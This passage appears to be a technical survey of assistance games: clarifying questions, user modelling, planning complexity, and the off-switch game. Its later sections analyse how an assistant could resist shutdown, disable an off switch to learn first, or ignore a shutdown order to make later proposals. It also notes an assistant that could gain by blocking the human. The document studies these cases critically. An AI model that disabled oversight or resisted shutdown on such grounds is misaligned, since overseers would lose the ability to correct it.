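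Dieckow and Murena tested this on simulated users walking to a target across a grid with landmarks that attracted or repelled them. When the assistant already knew the user, planning around the user's habits earned more reward on average than suggesting the best route, especially when users were unlikely to accept advice. In a map with strongly repellent zones, an assistant that had to learn about the user also beat best-route advice for α up to 0.3, and did as well as one that knew the user from the start. Performance dropped most when the assistant greatly overestimated α. In the accounting example, overestimating α can leave the user worse off than having no help, whereas underestimating it only misses a possible gain.

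In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict how players of a given rating would continue. They compared the move that the model predicted would turn out best for a player with the move preferred by Stockfish, a top chess engine that assumes perfect play afterwards. Twenty people continued 600 games after one of these moves, or a typical human move, had been played for them. Players rated under 2000 won significantly more often after the model's move than after Stockfish's. There was no difference for players rated above 2000.

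The researchers picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points, so the study shows that the effect is real but not how large it usually is. In their simulations on randomly chosen positions, a single such move gained a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. Stockfish's moves did better when the assistant stepped in often, since the player then had fewer chances to make mistakes.

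The players could not refuse the move. When users can refuse, their refusals are also evidence, but a refusal can have more than one reason. The shopkeeper may reject a complete reorganisation of her disk because she dislikes it, or because she can't tell whether it is safe. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) includes both reasons in its user model, where the probability that she accepts depends on how much the proposal would improve things for her, minus a penalty that grows with its distance from what she has now. Without the penalty, an assistant would treat every refusal of a large change as evidence about her goals.

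They also prove that the assistant learns most about this penalty from a proposal she will probably reject. It learns little from small changes, which she can check easily whatever her penalty is, or from huge ones, which she will refuse regardless. In their example, a proposal at distance t has benefit t and penalty t²/2, so she is more likely to accept than refuse up to t = 2. The most informative proposal is at about t = 3, where she accepts roughly one time in six. In simulations where the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from her responses did better than one that sought immediate acceptance.

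How often a user accepts an assistant's advice is a poor measure of how well the assistant knows the user. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) reports that acceptance rose over the first five interactions, probably because the assistant's model of the user had improved. Over the next five, the model's estimate of the reward kept improving while acceptance stayed flat. Acceptance then fell, probably because few worthwhile changes were left.

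### What a question is worth

Instead of waiting for evidence, the assistant can ask. As with the shopkeeper's check of the folder, this pays if the better decision it allows is worth more than the trouble:

net value of a question = average reward of the best action after the answer − reward of the best action now − cost of the question.

Suppose the shopkeeper types "make room on the disk". The agent thinks it 70% likely that she wants it to archive the photographs and 30% likely that she wants unused programs removed. The right job scores 10 and the wrong one 2. If the agent acts now, it should archive the photographs, which scores an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If she always answers correctly, asking first leads to a score of 10, which is 2.4 higher, so the agent should ask if the question itself lowers the score by less than that.

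If she is distracted and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the agent does the right job 90% of the time and earns 9.2 on average, so the answer is worth 1.6. If the agent was already 95% sure about the photographs and she answers "programs", Bayes' rule gives only a 32% chance that her answer is right, so the agent should archive the photographs anyway. Her answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, but it is worth nothing because it can't change what the agent does.

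Apart from any penalty for asking, a question never lowers the expected reward of an assistant that has the right user model and picks its best action, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Whether to ask also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the shopkeeper can correct a wrong job afterwards, so the assistant still earns 10, minus 3 for her trouble. Acting first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, while asking, with a penalty of 1, is worth 9.0, so the assistant should start without asking. It should ask first if the wrong job can't be undone.

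### Asking in ordinary language

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced REVOIR, a method that applies the same calculation to real requests, where the possible goals and their probabilities aren't given. The paper defines a conversational assistance game, in which the state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far, and θ is the user's intent, written in plain language. The shared reward is the value of the final result minus penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action. In some versions the assistant's answer ends the game, and in others the user can correct it.

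REVOIR uses a language model for every part of the calculation. In the question-answering tests it works as follows:

1. It proposes five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts five candidate questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the answer a user with each intent would give, updates its belief, and estimates how good its next response would be.
4. It does the same for answering now and, if the user can object, for the correction that might follow.
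5. It asks the best question if that has a higher value, after costs, than answering.

The user model is the language model itself, prompted to play someone with a given intent. REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, has 2,000 ambiguous questions. "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", for instance, has a different answer for each version of the film. A separate language model plays the user, and another scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The baselines include answering directly and ReAct, a common method in which a model writes out its reasoning between actions. REIGN is a variant of REVOIR that values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty, and entropy thresholding asks until uncertainty falls below a fixed level. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

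| Method | Score, answer is final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Entropy thresholding | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 0.536 | 9.1 | 0.556 | 10.2 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.562 | 3.9 |

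The word budget sets how long messages can be before they are penalized. The scores are close, and REVOIR's main advantage is that it interrupts the user less. With its smallest budget, it nearly matches ReAct's score while asking about half as many questions, or making fewer than half as many interruptions when the user can correct it. With its largest budget, REVOIR makes fewer total interruptions when corrections are possible than when they are not, while the other methods that ask questions make more.

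Stronger models did not make the calculation unnecessary. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above low, it asked very few questions under ReAct, and its scores did not improve consistently. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat every method that asks questions, apparently because it listed the actors from several versions of the film, which the benchmark's scoring fails to penalize.

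REVOIR's lead was larger on ADAPT, where an agent cooks in a simulated household for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a baseline that always asks, by about 6 points. This may be because the hard part of this task is using the answers well, which REVOIR does by keeping an explicit belief about each preference.

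### Learning when to ask

Listing several answers, as Gemini did, can be a sensible alternative to guessing or asking. It works better on a large screen than through a voice assistant in a car. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train a model to choose among all three. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus one penalty for each question and another for each word of the answer. The prompt specifies both penalties.

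In training, one copy of the model Gemma 2 9B plays the user and another plays the assistant. They hold many conversations about each ambiguous query under different reward penalties. The method finds the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all meanings of the query, then fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversations that use that sequence. Without averaging, the method would treat a lucky guess at the user's meaning as good judgement.

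On ambiguous queries from the benchmark AmbigQA, the trained model earned an average reward of 6.6. The same model earned 1.3 when it always answered directly and −20 when prompted to reason about the penalties. On PACIFIC, a benchmark of questions about financial documents, the trained model earned 54, compared with 42 for always answering directly and 45 for always asking first. The trained model asked questions in 55% of AmbigQA conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only a prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose.

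REVOIR needs no training but repeats its calculation at every turn. In the CondAmbigQA tests with the small Llama model, it used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct. The self-play method does most of that calculation during training, and the trained model handled penalties it had not seen before. But its conversations end with the assistant's answer, so it can't learn that acting first and accepting a correction sometimes incurs a smaller penalty. The two methods' scores are not comparable because the datasets and scoring rules differ.

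Both methods assume that the user has one fixed intent during the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and introduces open-universe assistance games, which replace θ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, the paper's method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. One version ranks them by comparing pairs. This partly answers the objection that an assistant can only consider goals from a list its designers fixed in advance.

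The hard part is still coming up with the right goal. In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison ranked a correct goal first every time when the candidates included one. Asking the model for the most likely goal succeeded about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates, pairwise comparison's success rate fell to 33%, no better than the other methods. In full conversations about shopping, household tasks and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants without explicit goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models did most of the scoring.

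### When the model of the user is wrong

The block-building game shows what a wrong user model can cost. Take b = 0.2 again, and suppose the human makes no random errors and really does want the wide shape one time in five. The pair then builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Robot assumes she is literal | Robot assumes she is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| She is literal | 20% | 40% |
| She is pedagogic | 20% | 0% |

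The pragmatic robot does best with a pedagogic human. But a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then mistakes this for a signal and builds the wide one.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game where both sides have the same payoff. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, because the pedagogic human has adapted to that robot. A literal robot also does at least as well with a literal human as a pragmatic robot does, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to that human. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of human it has is therefore safer if it assumes she is literal.

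Milli and Dragan also tested this on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Half the people scored only for their own route, and the others knew that a learner would see their route and earn them a bonus. The pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot had no advantage over the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts the pragmatic robot more. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help.

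Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control whether or not its model of her is accurate. This is true in their game, where the human cannot get the wide shape from a literal robot but can get either shape from a pragmatic one once she knows how it interprets her moves. That favours pragmatic assistants for people who use them often enough to learn their conventions. Milli and Dragan's result is a better guide for first-time users.

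Questions carry a similar risk. An agent that is 95% sure the shopkeeper wants her photographs archived earns 9.6 on average by acting at once. If it asks her first and trusts her answers, which are wrong one time in ten, it earns 9.2 on average. The guarantee that asking never hurts does not apply here, because it assumes the agent knows how reliable her answers are.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder error. Their simulated user gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time, which REVOIR's user model did not account for. REVOIR still scored highest when its answer was final, and it held up at much higher rates of such replies, while the ReAct methods got worse. But a dismissive reply mostly wastes a question, and the test did not include users who confidently give a wrong answer.

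They also checked the simulated user against people. Nine annotators read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user rejected. Most of these disagreements involved answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the question's intended meaning. An assistant that relies on users to correct it after it acts would leave such mistakes in place.

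## Computing an assistant's policy: hardness, algorithms and measured results

The methods in the previous section avoid planning the whole game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look one question ahead, and Lazarski and Fisac rely on each goal having its own moves. The difficulty of planning a whole game depends mainly on the number of goals and on whether the human sees everything the assistant sees.

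### Why exact solutions are expensive

In Malik and colleagues' example, a human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three moves at every step: add one ingredient, add the other, or do nothing. The coordinator from the basic game chooses a move for the robot and a rule that gives the human a move for each possible recipe. Two recipes therefore give 3² × 3 = 27 choices per step, and six give 2,187. In general there are |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| choices, which grows exponentially with the number of possible goals.

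The kitchen is still the easier case because the human sees everything the robot sees, whereas the shopkeeper and her coding agent each know things the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues note that a game like the shopkeeper's is computationally equivalent to a decentralised POMDP with two players, who share a reward but act on separate observations. Finding an optimal policy pair is therefore **NEXP-hard** in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, which is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

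The difficulty comes from the number of possible policies. A policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations a player might have had. Suppose each player always has two actions and gets one of two observations after each move. Over three moves, a player can be in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which allows 2⁷ = 128 policies for each player and 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five moves, there are 31 situations and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Algorithms can skip most of these pairs, but none can solve every such game in time that grows as a polynomial (such as the square or cube) of the game's size. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves this for games of limited length, without relying on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. In practice, according to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), solving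 them may take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

These results concern the worst case, so particular kinds of game can still be much easier.

### Using what the human knows

Malik and colleagues removed the exponent for the basic game in 2018. Exact planners work backwards from the last step using the **Bellman update**, which calculates the value of acting now from the values of what can follow. Each robot plan they evaluate already includes the robot's response to each human move. For example, a plan might be "add meat now, then help with soup if she adds tomatoes and with a sandwich if she doesn't". A human who knows the recipe and sees everything can work out her best move against that plan. The planner can calculate this move for her, once per recipe, instead of trying every rule she might follow, so it only has to search over the robot's own moves.

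This reduces the work at each step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|, and the resulting policy is still optimal. With two ingredients, the solution times were:

| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on the value of each move given the robot's plan, as a Boltzmann-rational human's choices do.

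In one of the solved games, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Adding bread would do more to make the sandwich, but the soup also needs bread, so waiting signals her goal more clearly. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human signaled her goal in this way. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not.

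### A game with 10^400 goals

The modified update still needs a separate calculation for every goal. Laidlaw and colleagues built a test with about 10^400 possible goals, too many for any computer to list. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each possible house is a goal, and only the human sees the intended one, shown as a transparent blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

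Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it, which turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker. They first tried PPO, a model-free learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that have earned more reward, without predicting what will happen next. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also varied with the human's moves, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the assistant's moves.

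Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra training signal for placing correct ones, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding it only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the reward still to come, the human's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. The assistant then plans by tree search:

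1. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those with high estimated value, those the network recommends and those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward for both actions by averaging over the predicted blocks.
4. It continues until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the remaining reward. The search uses this estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.
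5. After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often.

After each batch of games, training moves the network's outputs towards the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's actions and the true house. The training program has access to the true house, although the assistant never sees it during play.

Predicting each position separately requires 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of 10^400 possible houses. These are enough to estimate the reward because every block scores independently, but they would not be enough if the value of one item depended on another. For instance, the shopkeeper may not mind losing one of two copies of her invoices, but she would mind losing both.

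In 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not trained on, a simulated human achieved the following:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in tests when it chose actions directly from its network, without search, though search matters for training.

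### Which simulated human to train with

An assistant trained this way is a best response to a simulated human, so it may fail with real people if the simulation is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games and compared eight human models with the recordings. Two models only pursued the reward, and one of these was roughly Boltzmann-rational. After ten minutes, both had built at least 99% of the house, while real people had built 80%. Models that imitated the recorded actions predicted single moves much better, but their small errors accumulated, and the best predictor among them had built only 41%. A model that combined imitation with tree search, called piKL, built 75% and predicted moves almost as well. Assistants trained with piKL models generally worked best when paired with each of the eight models, and those trained with the reward-pursuing models worked worst.

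With a piKL human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and saved the human about 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to predict the human's next action, much like code autocompletion, saved about five. Further training to imitate an expert human assistant made almost no difference, but the imitation data came from only nine games, so this is little evidence of what imitation could do with plenty of expert examples. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF because it is hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation, so their argument that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive remains theoretical.

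In a follow-up study, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varied order, alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them. Learning this way works well where mistakes are easy to undo, as they are in this game.

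### Training language models on a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train a language model in an assistance game. The actions are messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model simulates the user, and another, given the description, evaluates the result. In 2026 at least two groups trained assistants on objectives of this form, though with small models.

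*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. The simulated user and the judges had access to the user's intent, but the assistant did not. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another had been fine-tuned on what real people wrote to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the original model, which is no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

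A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real conversations, increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the original from 68% to 75%. Switching the best role-playing simulator to a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the win rate only from 61% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. As in Minecraft, training with a simulated human that resembled real people produced a better assistant.

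In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the user's reply, similar to how AssistanceZero predicts the human's next action. The assistant can ask a question or write a draft. If it drafts, it predicts how the user would respond and revises until it expects the user to be satisfied or reaches a limit, and only then shows the draft. During training, the simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, so the assistant can learn from those predictions too. The reward is the quality of the result minus a small penalty for the user's effort.

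Accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 79.6%. Training on predictions, with the reward unchanged, cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing and improved the results. Encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its score in all three domains.

These tests involved no people, and the simulated user was a prompted language model. Simulators of that kind did not improve Suh and colleagues' assistant for real users. Suh and colleagues also found that the choice of simulator made a large difference in creative writing and editing but no significant difference in mathematics and coding, so the gains in writing are the least likely to carry over to people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tests its assistants with real users, after training them on requests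 with details deliberately left out and with varying limits on interaction.

The judge is another weak point. Suh and colleagues use a language model's assessment of the conversation as the reward, not a direct function of θ, and they acknowledge that an assistant can overfit to a judge's biases. For coding, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hidden software tests, which are harder to exploit but cover only what their designers thought to test.

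In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) fine-tune assistants on existing text to increase the user's empowerment, the influence-based objective described earlier. This avoids having to infer a reward. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

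### What a learning guarantee promises

All these assistants train before they meet their user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) instead studies a human and an assistant who learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the human sees what she wants this time and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the basic game, the assistant sees the reward, which requires someone to score every round.

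Their measure of failure is **assistance regret**:

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

They prove that the two can learn efficiently with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the learners are guaranteed a long-run average of at least about 0.57. The learners may do better, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

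The hard part is choosing what each human action should mean. Suppose the shopkeeper has two buttons and six possible wishes. Routine A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, routine B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and routine C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Assigning B and C to the buttons covers all six wishes, while any pair that includes A covers only five, even though A satisfies the most wishes on its own. With three routines she can check every pair, but with hundreds of routines and dozens of buttons there are far too many combinations to check.

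The two rates describe how quickly the average regret per round falls toward zero. In the first version, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 times a constant. In the second, total regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and the average is about 0.01 times a constant. Halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds in the first version and four times as many in the second.

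In both versions, the human's algorithm plans a policy for each player and rarely changes the plan. In the first version, the assistant discovers each change by trial and error. In the second, the human and assistant agree beforehand on a random sequence of human actions that signals a change, and on a code for spelling out the assistant's new policy. The signal is long enough that it is unlikely to occur by accident. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the signal takes eight actions and the new policy takes another ten.

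A shopkeeper won't run such an algorithm or press eighteen buttons in a coded order unrelated to what she wants at the time. If she follows her own habits instead, the assistant's half of the method will still eventually do nearly as well as the best fixed response to those habits, provided they don't depend on what the assistant does. Even that response may be much worse than what the two could achieve with a better shared code.

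"Eventually" may also mean a long time. With ten actions each, the multiplier on T^(3/4) in the first bound is about 100 even without its logarithms and constants, so the bound is not useful until T passes 100 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster.

The theorem also requires the whole sequence of her wishes to be fixed before play starts. The guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each wish in response to earlier rounds. With three possible wishes and two signals, such an adversary can keep the pair's score at least 1/6 of a point per round below that of the best pair in hindsight, however long they play. An assistant that influences what its user wants also breaks the assumption, even if nobody intends harm.

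For the shopkeeper, the theorem's most serious limitation is that it assumes every round starts afresh. A mistake causes a loss of at most 1 and does not affect later options, so the assistant can learn by trial and error. The theorem does not cover mistakes such as deleting her invoices, which would affect every later round in which she needs them.

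## The off-switch game: when an uncertain assistant defers to the human

A human who can switch the assistant off before it acts can prevent a mistake like deleting the invoices. But an assistant rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to stop the human from doing so, because it gets no reward once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this conflict in the off-switch game.

### The game and its main result

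The assistant has one action in mind, whose value to the human is u. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, without giving her a chance to object, which earns u,
- switch itself off, which earns 0,
- tell her its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which earns u, or switches it off, which earns 0.

The human knows u, the assistant has only a belief about it, and both receive the same payoff. Acting at once could mean disabling a physical switch or, for a coding agent, running a command without asking permission.

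Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits, a human who judges perfectly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. This prevents an average loss of 4 and raises the average to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The same reasoning works for any belief. A rational human who knows u lets the action go ahead exactly when u is at least 0, so waiting earns max(u, 0), the larger of the two. Whatever u is, this is no less than u and no less than 0. The same is therefore true of the averages:

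E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E is the average over the assistant's belief. The right-hand side is the best the assistant can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks that u could be positive or negative. It needs no separate rule about obedience, because her decision tells it something it doesn't know.

This result depends on her decision being related to u. If she pressed the switch half the time regardless of the action, waiting would earn only 1, and the assistant would do better to act. The result also assumes she knows everything relevant about the action, which is false when the assistant has seen something relevant that she hasn't.

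### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting earns

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p,

which beats 2 only if p is below 0.4. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.1 errs 27% of the time here, so the assistant still waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

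They also derive a formula for an assistant whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the assistant's best choice alone, is

σ² × (sensitivity of her choice to u) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess).

Sensitivity is the average increase in the probability that she allows the action for each unit increase in u. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her decisions depend on u. With a mean of 2 and a perfectly rational human, the assistant gains about 3 by waiting if the standard deviation is 9.8, as in the example, but less than 0.01 if it is 1.

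*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann form. Its model needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. If she stops a good action with probability m and lets a bad one through with probability n, the assistant in the example earns 6 − 6m − 4n on average by waiting.

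Only wrongful refusals give the assistant a reason to bypass the shopkeeper. A person who approves everything has m = 0 and n = 1, so waiting earns 2, the same as acting. Anthropic's testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. If the shopkeeper did the same and also stopped 3% of good actions, waiting would still earn about 2.4, more than acting. The assistant would then bypass her only if it was more than about 82% sure that the action was good.

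### More rounds, and answers that take effort

In the original game, an assistant that switches off loses only the action that the human refused, because there is no later round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) adds later rounds. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an assistant is **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) Suppose a human with perfect judgement switches the assistant off after a bad proposal, but the assistant has another idea that is 60% likely to be worth +10 and otherwise worth −10. Shutting down earns 0, while staying idle for a round and then proposing the new idea earns 6 on average, because she would reject the idea if it were bad. The assistant therefore ignores the switch, even though it trusts her judgement of the first proposal.

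Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. She can use it if a later proposal might be worthwhile. If she still orders a shutdown, the assistant can conclude that it has nothing better to offer, so it has no reason to resist.

This repair requires her to judge everything the assistant might do later, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes about long plans. She could approve small steps instead, but she would have to answer far more often. If each answer reduces the payoff by c, waiting for a perfect judge yields 6 − c in the original example, so asking is worthwhile only while c is below 4. Small steps may also be no easier to judge. A reader commenting on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* objected that people can't tell what a program will do from the individual bits it sends over the internet.

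Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. An assistant that asks about every tiny movement is safe but useless, and one that sometimes acts without asking but stops when told may be preferable. They also note that the assistants in their examples usually respond to a refusal by pausing or seeking more information, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected action. That would protect the shopkeeper's folder, but she still couldn't turn the assistant off.

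### What happens as the assistant learns

If the assistant believes that the action is good with probability q, acting earns 20q − 10 and waiting earns 10q − 10p. Waiting is better than acting only if p is below 1 − q, which means that she must be wrong less often than the assistant would be if it acted. As the assistant becomes more confident, fewer people meet that standard:

| Assistant's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for one who errs 10% of the time | Waiting wins if she errs less than |
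|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

At 95% confidence, even a human who judges perfectly adds only 0.5 to the expected payoff, so the assistant won't ask her if doing so reduces the payoff by more than that. The assistant keeps deferring at higher confidence when mistakes are much worse than delays. Suppose deleting a folder gains 10 if the folder is disposable and loses 100 if it isn't. An assistant that is 95% sure the folder is disposable should still ask anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, that limit falls to about 1%.

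This is the basis of an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls **fully updated deference**. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The objection is that uncertainty makes an assistant defer only while it can still learn from the human's decisions. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on its conclusions like any other assistant with a fixed goal.

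An assistant that foresees this may resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Suppose it is 60% confident that its action is good and she errs one time in five, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 4. If it could disable the switch, study her for a week and then judge the action with only a 5% chance of error, the expected value would be 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that her decision about the switch is the assistant's only source of information in their game, and that other sources could give it a reason to disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

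Defenders reply that she benefits from this if the assistant's belief is accurate, because she gets 5.5 instead of 4. They argue that insisting on the switch would only protect her right to make a worse decision. In a comment on the 2022 post, Gleave concedes that this may be acceptable if the assistant has learned her preferences perfectly.

But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the assistant is wrong without knowing it. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident when the evidence justifies only 50%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The assistant expects to earn 0.5 more by acting than by waiting for her decision. In fact, acting earns 0 on average and waiting would have earned 4. Gleave makes the same point with an assistant that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream, and so may attribute their request for chocolate to a bias.

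Making the assistant permanently unsure is a poor solution. If the action is 95% likely to be good and the human errs 27% of the time, an assistant programmed to believe 60% will wait and earn about 6.8 on average, when it could have earned 9 by acting. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, average reward was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced reward more when the assistant had more actions to choose from. Whether an assistant can safely defer less therefore depends on whether its confidence is justified.

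### When the assistant's model is wrong

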